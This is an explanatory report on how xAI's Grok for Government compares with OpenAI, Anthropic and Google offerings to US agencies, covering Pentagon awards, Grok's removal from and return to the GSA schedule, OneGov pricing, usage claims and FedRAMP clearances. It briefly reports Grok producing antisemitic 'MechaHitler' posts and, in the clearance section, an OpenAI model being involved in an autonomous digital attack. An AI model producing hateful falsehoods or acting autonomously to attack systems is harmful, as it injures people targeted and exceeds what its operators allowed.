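# Grok for Government compared with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's offerings to US agencies

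## What did the four companies offer the US government, and how did xAI enter the market?

Grok for Government is the product line through which xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, sells its Grok models to US public bodies. Grok is a large language model, a program that writes text and computer code in response to typed requests. Most people know it as the chatbot on Musk's social network X. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) sell the same kind of software to the same customers. All four companies launched government products between early June and late August 2025 and won Pentagon awards of the same maximum size. By the end of September, they had all agreed to sell to civilian agencies for a dollar or less. xAI had the most difficulty, as the government listed Grok, dropped it and listed it again within about two months.

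### Who buys AI for the government

Civilian agencies do much of their buying through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. GSA (2025) reports that it oversees more than $110 billion in products and services through federal contracts. Its main tool is the Multiple Award Schedule, a long-term list of approved vendors and prices. Claude has joined the list, and Anthropic's *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude* explains that this gives agencies prices and terms that GSA has already negotiated and that already comply with federal purchasing rules. Vendors often list through a reseller, as xAI did with Carahsoft.

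A place on the schedule allows a company to sell to agencies, but the company earns nothing until an agency orders something. GSA can also withdraw the place, as it did to Anthropic in 2026 after President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology.

Since April 2025 GSA has also run OneGov, a programme that produced the deals at a dollar or less by negotiating with each vendor as if the whole federal government were one customer. GSA's third channel is USAi, a governmentwide AI platform that it opened in August 2025. A company could be on the schedule without a OneGov deal or a place on USAi, and that was roughly xAI's position in July 2025.

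The Pentagon has its own buyer, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works to speed up the military's use of data and AI. CDAO (2025) emphasized that it used its own purchasing authority for the July awards. It did not need GSA's agreement, which largely explains how xAI could win a Pentagon award in the same summer that GSA dropped it.

### The four product lines

Anthropic moved first, launching Claude Gov on 5 June 2025, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic launches Claude Gov models for national security*. Claude Gov is a set of models available only to national security customers who work in classified environments. Anthropic said in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that agencies were already using the models on the day of the launch. Compared with ordinary Claude, Claude Gov refuses less often when given classified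 material and is better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, languages and dialects important to national security, and cybersecurity data. A person familiar with the product said it could run in top secret settings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

Claude for Government is a separate product from Claude Gov and is meant for sensitive but unclassified work. It would suit a benefits office, but an analyst reading intercepted messages would need Claude Gov. Claude for Government is authorized at the High level of FedRAMP, the federal programme for assessing cloud security.

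OpenAI for Government followed on 16 June. It was partly a reorganisation, bringing under one name the company's existing work with the national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury (OpenAI, 2025). Federal, state and local bodies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot for large organisations, or ChatGPT Gov, an edition released earlier for agencies. The company also offered hands-on support, advance information about upcoming products and, "on a limited basis", custom models for national security.

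xAI announced Grok for Government on 14 July, under the name xAI for Government. It was for federal, state, local and national security customers (xAI, 2025). The offer centred on xAI's commercial products: Grok 4 (its newest model at the time), a research feature called Deep Search, and the ability to operate other software tools. xAI also promised custom models for national security and "critical science", custom applications in fields such as healthcare, and engineers with government security clearances to help agencies install the products. Much of the announcement described future plans, such as making models available "soon" in classified environments, where Anthropic's models were already available.

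Google was the last to announce its offering, on 21 August, and its Gemini for Government was the broadest package. According to *Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’* (Dahut, 2025), agencies would get the Gemini models, search across their own files, image and video generation, and NotebookLM, a tool for questioning a set of documents. They would also get ready-made agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps, and the means for employees to build their own. Administrators could control who used which agent. Agencies could adapt a model to their own data through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers.

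Each company emphasized a different strength. Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, contrasted a "complete AI platform" with the many bare models that others had offered. OpenAI stressed its reach and the time ChatGPT could save on paperwork. *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) describes OpenAI's August agreement with GSA, which was for the whole executive branch. The evidence for the time savings came from a pilot among Pennsylvania state employees, which OpenAI said saved them about 105 minutes a day in June and about 95 in August. Anthropic presented its caution as a qualification for government work. Two of its announcements that summer, one about the Pentagon and one about the GSA schedule, used the same phrase, "rigorous safety testing, collaborative governance development, and strict usage policies."

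xAI stressed tailoring and people. That was less distinctive than it sounds, since Anthropic had custom models in service and OpenAI was offering them to selected customers. The cleared engineers were a more specific promise. xAI also had a slogan. Katie Miller, a former White House aide who had gone to work for the company, called Grok the "only truth-seeking AI available to the US Government", as Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported. Within weeks, critics would be holding Grok to exactly that standard.

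### The Pentagon awards of July 2025

On the day xAI launched its product line, CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop "agentic AI workflows". In these workflows, a model carries out a series of steps rather than answering one question at a time as a chatbot does. Doug Matty, then the head of CDAO, named warfighting, intelligence and business systems as areas for using them.

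The Defense Department had announced OpenAI's award a month earlier, in June, for both office functions and frontline operations, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). OpenAI's own post described milder uses, with examples from military healthcare, purchasing data and cyber defence. Anthropic described its award as a two-year "other transaction agreement", a contract that lets the Pentagon pay for prototypes outside the ordinary procurement rules. Anthropic would build prototypes tuned on defence data, work with defence experts on how adversaries might use AI, and exchange technical findings with the department.

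A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, and it can spend far less. CDAO committed $1.9 million at the outset of OpenAI's award, just under one per cent of the ceiling, for work running to July 2026, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. The common description of these awards as $200 million contracts is therefore a badly misleading guide to revenue. The figure also doesn't help to rank the companies, because it was the same for all four. In July xAI gained standing by being on the same list as Google when it was only two years old.

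### On the schedule, off it and back

xAI's dealings with GSA had begun earlier that summer. GSA employees met xAI representatives on 4 June, without Musk, a source told the trade outlet that published FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. Its reporters also found an xAI service agreement on Carahsoft's website, in a file with the wording "GSA Approved 6.26.25". Grok joined the Multiple Award Schedule in late June, and a OneGov deal like those of its rivals was close, according to Landymore, in *White House Orders Government Workers to Deploy Elon Musk’s “MechaHitler” AI*, who was relaying reports in the magazine Wired.

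In early July, Musk announced an improved Grok, and shortly afterwards the chatbot began producing antisemitic posts on X. Some praised Hitler, and in others Grok called itself "MechaHitler" or offered conspiracy theories about people with Jewish surnames. PolitiFact reported that xAI took the chatbot offline temporarily. The company later apologised and blamed an update to a code path. CDAO announced its award about a week after the posts.

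One employee told Wired that GSA's leaders were still asking "Where are we on Grok?" the following week, which baffled staff. Landymore dates the removal to early August. That month GSA approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for federal use, signed OneGov agreements with their makers, and opened USAi without Grok. FedScoop noticed that Carahsoft had taken down its federal listing for xAI and was advertising only a state and local one.

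A GSA spokesperson told FedScoop that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination" and that the agency was treating every company equally. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said his staff would test Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and take the results to a safety board.

Within weeks, Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm, the Federal Acquisition Service, wrote in an email obtained by Wired, "Team: Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". He asked for someone to contact Carahsoft immediately. By that Friday, Grok 3 and Grok 4 were on GSA Advantage, the online shop where agencies place orders. On 25 September, GSA announced a OneGov agreement for Grok 4 and a faster variant at 42 cents per agency, with xAI engineers to help agencies set it up. Musk thanked Trump in the release.

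The email is good evidence that Grok had been removed from the schedule, and that a senior official ordered it restored and attributed the order to the White House. The email does not identify anyone at the White House or give a reason for the removal.

Two unnamed sources told Wired they believed the antisemitic posts were why the deal fell through. heise online's *Grok's anti-Semitic tirades cost xAI government contract* described this as a suspicion. Other accounts were firmer, such as The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk’s xAI a huge contract*, which reported that officials backed out after the slurs began. Its headline describes staff explaining to their superiors what Grok had just done.

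The suspicion is probably right, but the removal came a month after the posts, and there was another possible cause. Musk and Trump had quarrelled in public in June, and Trump had threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. However, GSA put Grok on the schedule later in the same month as the removal, which counts against that explanation. The unfinished safety tests might also explain why Grok was absent from USAi, but they are unlikely to explain why it was removed from a list it had already joined.

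### Objections to buying Grok

On 11 July, before the Pentagon award, a bipartisan group of House members led by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer complained about the posts. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the award itself, citing Grok's record of misinformation and offensive output, xAI's possible access to sensitive government data, and the chance that Musk was profiting improperly from his time in government (Senator Warren's office, 2025). Musk had spent the first months of the year cutting other firms' federal contracts through the Department of Government Efficiency. Warren argued that Grok was a special case because Musk had invited users of X to help train it, though she conceded that every chatbot makes mistakes.

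A coalition led by the consumer group Public Citizen made the most developed case. It wrote to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, in August 2025, October 2025 and February 2026. The October letter, Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), had 25 signatories and based its argument entirely on the Trump administration's own rules.

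The argument against GSA's purchase of Grok is based on federal AI policy. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. An OMB memorandum of April 2025 requires an agency to stop using an AI system if it cannot properly reduce the risks, and a companion memorandum applies the same standard to purchases. Grok had produced racist, antisemitic and false content, so on this argument GSA should not have bought it, or should at least have published an assessment showing that it complied.

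To support its case, the coalition quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had testified in the Senate that September. When Senator Jacky Rosen gave him examples of Grok's antisemitic output, he answered that they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate". Senator Ed Markey showed him a post in which Grok described itself as trained to be a conservative alternative. Kratsios replied that "if the model wasn't truth seeking or accurate, it would violate" the order.

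Public Citizen slightly overstated the case when it called this an official acknowledgment that Grok's outputs broke the rules. Kratsios condemned particular outputs and gave a conditional answer about the model. A defender of the purchase could say that xAI had since corrected the fault, or that an agency's version of Grok would behave differently from the one on X. But either defence needs test results, which the coalition had asked the government to publish. This makes the demand for a published assessment much harder to rebut than the demand for a ban.

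The government replied in general terms. GSA told Mathews in July that it welcomed "all American companies and models who abide by our terms and conditions", and the Pentagon said it was excited to work with xAI and the others. xAI had apologised for the posts, but it did not respond when Mathews asked about its government business, and it gave FedScoop no comment in August.

Criticism of Grok continued into 2026 as its use spread. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution said that Grok "absolutely" had the kind of political agenda the administration claimed to be keeping out, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*. By then the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management were using it to some degree, and an Energy Department laboratory was testing it. Government technologists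 had given Wirtschafter the impression that ChatGPT and Claude were far more common.

### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI has changed owner and name since signing these agreements. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired it on 2 February 2026 (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). In May Musk said that xAI would stop operating as a separate company and become SpaceX's AI business (ProPakistani, *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI*). The name SpaceXAI became official in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), but it may change again. On 4 October Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported that Musk had said SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, after Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence".

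In December 2025 the Pentagon agreed to put "xAI for Government" on GenAI.mil, its internal platform for commercial AI models. When the product arrived on 31 August 2026, the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced it under yet another name, "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT joined the platform the same day and that Google's Gemini had been there since December 2025. Claude was missing because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use.

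Starshield was already SpaceX's brand for government satellites. The network adapts the technology of Starlink, the company's commercial internet service, for military jobs such as tracking targets and warning of missile launches, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon did not explain in its release whether Starshield AI is a subsidiary or a trading name. Most likely, SpaceX has moved Grok's defence sales under the brand its military customers already knew. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk’s Grok for military use* (2026) treats Starshield AI as the holder of xAI's contract, signed more than a year before.

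## What did a price of a dollar or less buy, and what replaced it?

The OneGov agreements of 2025 let an entire agency use a commercial AI product for a flat fee of a dollar or less. GSA announced all four agreements within about seven weeks. Grok's was delayed and came last.

| Company | Announced (2025) | Price per agency | Product | Term | Who could buy | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
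| OpenAI | 6 August | $1 | ChatGPT Enterprise | One year | Executive branch | 60 days of unlimited advanced models; training |
| Anthropic | 12 August | $1 | Claude Enterprise and Claude for Government | Up to one year | All three branches | Technical support |
| Google | 21 August | $0.47 | Gemini for Government | One year | Federal agencies | 20% off Google's own cloud services |
| xAI | 25 September | $0.42 | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | 18 months, to March 2027 | Federal agencies | Engineers; training |

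The products differed even though the fees were almost the same. GSA made Anthropic's offer available to the executive branch and, subject to their approval, to Congress and the courts. Google's fee covered its full suite, and GSA presented the offer as an addition to an earlier deal that cut the price of Google's office software by 71 per cent. According to GSA, OpenAI's one-dollar fee included 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models, which implies limits for the rest of the year.

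xAI's 42 cents bought a fairly basic version of Grok. GSA described an "upgrade path" to enterprise subscriptions with more features and higher rate limits, which are caps on how much a user can ask of a model in a given time. The subscriptions, unlike the basic version, were meant to line up with federal security standards. An agency that wanted to use Grok heavily or with sensitive data would therefore have needed to buy more. The engineers were the generous part of the offer, since a week of one engineer's time would cost xAI more than it could collect in fees from the whole government.

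GSA called the xAI agreement its "lowest price and longest duration to date". Spread over the full term, Grok cost an agency 2.3 cents a month, Gemini 3.9 cents, and ChatGPT and Claude 8.3 cents each. The claim was true among these four companies, but OneGov already included free products. Washington Technology's *GSA’s OneGov deals hype billions in savings* (2025) shows that Microsoft had an agreement before xAI did, and GSA's *OneGov IT* lists a year of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at no cost. GSA also had an arrangement for Llama, Meta's family of open models, which are free to download.

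In GSA's defence, neither Llama nor Microsoft's offer was quite a free chatbot for everybody, because an agency that runs Llama has to pay for the computers, and Microsoft's discounts were for customers who already held one of its expensive licences. Grok was probably the cheapest ready-to-use chatbot that any agency could order, at least until March 2026, when the AI search company Perplexity offered its product for 25 cents, according to Potomac Officers Club (2026). But the cheapest and most expensive of the four companies' offers differed by only six cents a month, so price can hardly have influenced any agency's choice.

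ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost agencies $191 per user per year, according to a GSA spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Under OneGov, an agency with 1,000 users paid $1 instead of the $191,000 a year it would have paid under the earlier contract.

### A dollar per agency or a dollar per user?

Accounts disagree about whether the $1 price covered a whole agency or one user. For ChatGPT, it covered the agency. GSA announced it that way, and the spokesperson said an agency would pay $1 whether it had 1,000 users or 5,000. But GSA listed ChatGPT at "$1 per user" in May 2026. This was probably a mistake, because GSA's list gave the price per agency later that year, according to *Beyond the $1 AI era*, a post by Cesario, Leffler and Wang for the software company Datadog.

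Claude's price seems to have changed from $1 per agency to $1 per user. GSA announced the per-agency price, but Claude was missing from the May 2026 list after GSA had removed Anthropic from the schedule. Once Claude was back, Cesario and colleagues found it listed at $1 per seat. Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, also reported $1 per user that September. At that rate, 1,000 users would cost $1,000, which is a thousand times the original price but still very low.

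### Why the companies sold so cheaply

Each use of a large language model costs money, so a company that charges an agency a dollar expects to make its money elsewhere. The sceptical columnist at Washington Technology compared the deals to those of suppliers to his family's restaurant, who sold one item at a loss to win orders for others. Shadid's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* compares them to the cheap pilots that Palantir and SpaceX used to get a foothold before winning large long-term contracts.

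In October 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* estimated that the company's new 40 per cent discount would save $1 billion. If all of that comes from the discount, agencies would be using $2.5 billion worth of Claude at list prices and paying Anthropic $1.5 billion. The estimate may be optimistic, but a company that expected even a fraction of that revenue would have good reason to give up a year of subscription fees.

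Critics worried about what would happen at renewal. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, made the fullest case in a March 2026 paper, described in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). She argues that a nominal price makes a purchase look low-risk, so an agency adopts the product before it knows the long-term cost. Employees then build projects and habits around it. By the time the promotion ends, switching would mean undoing months of work, so the vendor can charge more. Tillipman thinks this "behavioral" lock-in matters more than the technical kind.

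Federal purchasing rules already warn against below-cost offers for this reason. Tillipman advised agencies to settle renewal terms while they still had bargaining power. In August 2026, weeks before three of the deals were due to end, few terms were public. The reseller Carahsoft said that Gemini customers would have to renew at a per-user price, but did not state the price. It said that ChatGPT's price would depend on the number of users. Its page for Claude gave only the date access would end.

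Ask Sage, which sells AI services to government, had raised the same problem a year earlier. It filed protests with the Government Accountability Office, which hears disputes over federal contracts, against the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, complained that nobody knew the price for "year two, three, four or five", according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). He also said that the dollar bought only the chat interface, and that agencies would still pay regular fees for access to secure versions of the models. Chaillan had a commercial interest, but he was right about the missing prices.

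GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in, saying agencies can choose whichever product suits them and must still follow the normal ordering rules, including getting quotes. GSA's AI chief, Zach Whitman, described the deals as a way to buy tools for experiments on "low-risk use cases", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Sage, a NASA procurement official, said the deals had been "tremendous in order to really prove value".

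GSA could also have pointed out that an agency can try four rival products for less than three dollars. That should make the agency less dependent on any one of them, but only if it runs several side by side. The freedom to switch also does little to answer Tillipman, who accepts that agencies are free to leave but doubts that they will.

### From flat fees to paying by use

GSA announced the first replacement deal, with OpenAI, on 10 September 2026, three weeks before the old one ended. It runs for 27 months from 1 October. Agencies now pay for the tokens they use (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes), at a 50 per cent discount. There is no minimum order, and state, local and tribal governments can buy too. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also waiving a fee of $15 per user per month. OpenAI's *A new offer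 for US government organizations* restricts the discount to "eligible first-party usage", so agencies that reach the models through another company's cloud may not qualify.

Anthropic extended its old offer by a month, to 31 October, and announced a new one four days before it expired. The new offer gives 40 per cent off Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API (which lets an agency's own software use the models). State and local governments also qualify, and GSA's *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for super intelligence) lists the discount as lasting until January 2029.

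Google has kept its 47-cent price through two extensions. The first expired on Sunday 15 November, and GSA's website did not show the second until the following Tuesday (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). The offer now ends on 28 February 2027 and still includes 20 per cent off Google's cloud services.

xAI's offer has not changed, because its original 18 months are not over. In late November GSA was still listing "Grok for Government Teams" at 42 cents per agency until March 2027. Arriving last and signing for longer has left xAI with the only one of the four original deals that has needed neither an extension nor a replacement. GSA has not listed a price for Grok after March.

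The change to paying by use makes an agency's bill depend on how its employees use the model. Suppose an agency has 1,000 users and the list price averages $5 per million tokens, a round number chosen for simplicity. Of these users, 900 chat occasionally and use a million tokens a month each. The other 100 are programmers who run agents and use 50 million each.

- The agency uses 5.9 billion tokens a month, which would cost $29,500 at list price. With a 50 per cent discount it pays $14,750 a month, or $177,000 a year. The programmers account for 85 per cent of that.
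- If another 100 employees start running agents, the yearly bill rises to $324,000.
- If nobody runs agents and all 1,000 employees just chat, it falls to $30,000.

All three agencies would have paid $1 for ChatGPT in the first year. The first agency now pays slightly less than the $191,000 that subscriptions used to cost. OpenAI's waiver of the monthly fee saves the third agency $180,000 a year, six times as much as the discount on tokens. A 40 per cent discount would bring the first agency's bill to $212,400, but this doesn't mean Claude costs more than ChatGPT, because the two companies set their own list prices and their models use different numbers of tokens for the same job.

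GSA argues that under the new pricing agencies "pay only for what they use" and waste no money on idle accounts. Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing arm, called it "the next logical step" now that AI had become part of regular work. The analyst firm Gartner warned that costs are hard to predict under the new pricing because vendors are not open about how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, wrote that "a small group of power users can drive a disproportionate share of costs". Wilkinson (2026) presented both warnings alongside GSA's argument in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* and concluded that the new pricing replaces one cost problem with another.

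GSA tells buyers that usage costs "can grow quickly" and advises them to set limits and review consumption reports. A limit keeps the bill within budget, but employees may lose access partway through the month once it is reached.

The discounts have another weakness that the analysts did not mention. A promise of 50 per cent off fixes the government's share of the list price but not the list price itself. OpenAI's agreement offers some protection through its "most-favored pricing" terms, which Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) found in GSA's summary. Such terms normally oblige a seller to match the best price it gives comparable customers, but they would not stop OpenAI from raising its prices for everyone.

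The critics were right that prices would rise and that agencies would learn the new prices late. Their fear that vendors would exploit customers who couldn't easily switch has less support so far. Discounts of 40 and 50 per cent with no minimum spend suggest that the companies are still competing for this business. The end of the discounts will be a harder test, because employees will have had two more years to get used to the products.

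### How many people used them?

GSA has published figures only for OneGov as a whole. In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who runs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI products, bringing "availability" to about 3.4 million people, according to Government Executive's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026). That figure counts people with access, and a single order can give access to tens of thousands of employees who never open the program.

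There is no count of Grok users, only a short list of agencies, such as the Treasury, that were using or testing it in 2026. The list shows that some agencies took up the offer, but not how many people at each agency used Grok.

OpenAI reports the largest number of government users. In August 2026 a spokesperson told FedScoop that it had more than a million users in federal, state and local government. A month later the company said that more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT, which is a weaker claim because people with access may not use it.

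Anthropic reported in October that about 500 federal, state and local organisations used Claude. It said that weekly users of Claude for Government had risen about eightfold since February, and use across federal civilian agencies about 20-fold in a year. Anthropic did not give the starting numbers, which were probably small. Claude for Government became generally available only on 30 September, and President Trump's instruction to stop using Anthropic's products came early in the period. Still, such growth after that instruction is surprising and suggests that many civilian agencies wanted Claude.

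When FedScoop asked Google about use, the company replied with links to examples of agencies' projects. The best evidence of Gemini's use comes from the military. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, where Gemini was the first model, grew from 80,000 users to 1.5 million a day in about six months, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.

The four companies can't be ranked from these numbers. OpenAI counts people, while Anthropic counts organisations and reports growth. Both sets of figures include state and local governments, which could not buy through OneGov until the new deals. Both companies also chose which figures to publish. The closest direct comparison is still Valerie Wirtschafter's second-hand impression that Grok was well behind ChatGPT and Claude.

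### How GSA calculated its savings

GSA put OneGov's first-year savings at $1.1 billion in *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year*. By September 2026, it put the savings at $1.68 billion, about $1.4 billion of which came from AI agreements. GSA explained its method in Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026). It subtracts the price an agency paid from the standard commercial price and multiplies the result by the quantity. Where it has no transaction data, it adds savings that the vendors report.

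GSA calls the result "estimated cost avoidance", which is more accurate than "savings". The method assumes that agencies would have bought the same quantity at full price, but few would have. An agency that ordered ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for all its employees because the three together cost less than two dollars would hardly have bought all three at full price.

The result also depends heavily on which full price GSA uses. ChatGPT Enterprise typically costs businesses about $60 per user per month, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Is Offering ChatGPT Enterprise to the Entire Federal Government for $1*. An agency with 1,000 users avoids $720,000 a year in costs compared with that price, but only $191,000 compared with the $191 per user per year that the government had already negotiated. GSA's $1.4 billion works out to $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees it now counts as having access,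 more than twice the negotiated price for a year of ChatGPT.

The savings total also depends on the number of users, which a $1 order for a whole agency may not record. GSA probably relied on vendors for many of these numbers, and vendors benefit from large ones. Smeltzer has argued that the total may be too low because some agencies used OneGov prices to bargain for their own contracts, according to Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026). That is plausible, but it doesn't make up for counting subscriptions that agencies would never have bought.

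Outsiders have not been able to check the figures. In 2025 the Washington Technology columnist asked GSA for the contract numbers to track spending, and filed a formal request for copies of the agreements. He had received neither when he wrote. Better data should now exist, because OpenAI's new agreement requires the company to report usage and savings to GSA, with a review after one year, and metered bills record what agencies use.

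## Which products were cleared to handle which government data?

An agency that paid a dollar or less for a chatbot still had to decide what data its employees could enter. A medical record needs far more protection than a draft of a public statement. The 2025 offers differed far more in the data they were cleared to handle than in price. Anthropic already had a product cleared for the most sensitive unclassified work, while xAI could offer agencies only a possible upgrade.

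### How clearance works

Civilian agencies rely on FedRAMP, which assesses a cloud service once so that every agency can reuse the results. Traditionally it had three levels (Low, Moderate and High), based on how much harm a breach would do. Low suits information an agency could publish. High is for data whose loss could be catastrophic, as in law enforcement or emergency services.

Since the summer of 2026, FedRAMP has called its approval a certification and sorted services into four classes. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D roughly match the old Low, Moderate and High levels (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*).

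Under the older approval route, Rev5, a company describes its security controls at length and usually needs an agency to sponsor it. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that by late 2024 this was taking more than a year, sometimes nearly two, and that only a little over 350 services had finished in 13 years. FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, replaces much of the writing with measurable results that software can check, and requires no sponsor. As of early November 2026, no service had reached Class D through 20x, so every service approved at High had used Rev5.

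The Pentagon has its own scale of Impact Levels. IL4 and IL5 cover controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records, which the government must protect even though it isn't secret. IL5 is for the more sensitive kinds, and IL6 is for secret data. Top secret systems follow the intelligence agencies' rules instead.

Each agency makes the final decision by issuing an "authority to operate", in which one of its officials accepts the risk of running a system. FedScoop noted that agencies can approve a product that FedRAMP has not authorized. This is probably how several departments were able to use Grok in early 2026, before xAI had any FedRAMP authorization.

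Clearance applies to a product running in a particular place, not to the model inside it. For example, Microsoft (2025) reported that its Azure cloud had offered OpenAI's models at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 since September 2024, at IL6 since February 2025, and on its top secret cloud since early 2025. But ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI ran itself, had no FedRAMP authorization at any level, so agencies had no FedRAMP-approved way to use it even for a press release.

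### What the reviewers leave out

FedRAMP's reviewers examine matters such as who can access the data and how a company protects it. A High review covers more than 400 security controls and includes an assessment by an outside firm. It does not establish whether a chatbot's answers are true or politically neutral, so passing would not address Public Citizen's complaint about racist and false output from Grok. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that approving Grok would "undermine public trust" in the government's adoption of AI. She may be right, but a security review is poorly suited to blocking a chatbot for bias.

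The same gap applies to what a model might do when it acts on its own. In August 2026, OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to the FedRAMP version of ChatGPT, weeks after one of them was involved in an autonomous digital attack (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*).

FedRAMP can also approve products without establishing that they are secure. In 2024 its reviewers complained that Microsoft had not supplied proper security documentation for one of its largest cloud products, and they could not vouch for the product's security. FedRAMP approved it anyway, according to *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026). Tony Sager, who spent more than three decades at the National Security Agency, called the process "security theater". This case is a reason not to treat FedRAMP's levels as a precise measure of safety,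 though it doesn't make every authorization worthless.

### What each company could offer in 2025

Anthropic had the strongest position when its OneGov offer opened in August. Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* listed Claude for Government at FedRAMP High. The company also offered Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with authorizations up to FedRAMP High and IL5. But the $1 offer also included Claude Enterprise, which had no FedRAMP authorization and which Anthropic recommends only for government work that doesn't require one.

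Google's launch post said that Gemini for Government included "FedRAMP High-authorized security and compliance features", which could be misread as covering the whole package. In FedScoop's *Google's 'Gemini for Government' offers AI platform to federal agencies*, a Google spokesperson said that the individual features had High authorization, but that Google was still working out how the new platform as a whole would comply. According to Google, two parts of the package, the Gemini app and the Gemini tools in its office software, were the first AI assistants of their kind to reach High.

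OpenAI was selling ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 without a FedRAMP authorization. An agency with sensitive data could use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, but the $1 OneGov deal did not cover that access.

xAI had the least to show. Even the subscriptions on its "upgrade path" were only "aligned" with FedRAMP and the Impact Levels, in the words of GSA (2025). A company can align a product with a standard by its own account, whereas authorization requires the government to agree. Carahsoft's *Procure xAI Grok Enterprise through GSA OneGov* advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor checks how a company's controls worked over a period of time. That is real evidence of ordinary business security, but many software companies have one and it is not a government clearance.

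### A faster route for chatbots

In the middle of these launches, the government tried to speed up the reviews. The federal Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' technology chiefs, wrote to FedRAMP's board on 12 August 2025 asking it to give priority to AI chatbots. The new route opened six days later. To qualify, FedRAMP (2025) required a service to:

- have the features large organisations need, such as single sign-on and control over what each user can do
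- keep customers' data separate, so that nothing a model learned from it would leave the customer's environment without permission
- show demand from at least five major agencies, or have the council's recommendation
- be available on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

This process did not test accuracy or bias either. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service to qualify, and OpenAI no longer had to find a sponsor. The company had earlier approached USAID, the foreign aid agency, for help.

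GSA said that 20x cut the wait "from months to a few weeks", but OpenAI's review took longer. The company planned to reach Low by early November. FedRAMP dates OpenAI's certified status to 9 January 2026, which may be when it was approved at Low, and OpenAI announced Moderate on 27 April. The eight months from acceptance to Moderate were still much quicker than the old route.

xAI could not have qualified at the start, because GSA had just taken Grok off the schedule. By April 2026 five major agencies were using Grok, testing it or sponsoring its review, so xAI might have met the demand test by then. It chose to apply for High through Rev5 instead.

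### Civilian clearances by late 2026

OpenAI's Moderate authorization covers ChatGPT Enterprise and its API. It lets agencies review one set of security evidence, but each agency must still decide whether to authorize use (OpenAI, 2026). The cleared version is more limited than the commercial one. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the web version supports only ordinary chat, and an agency's software must connect through a separate government address.

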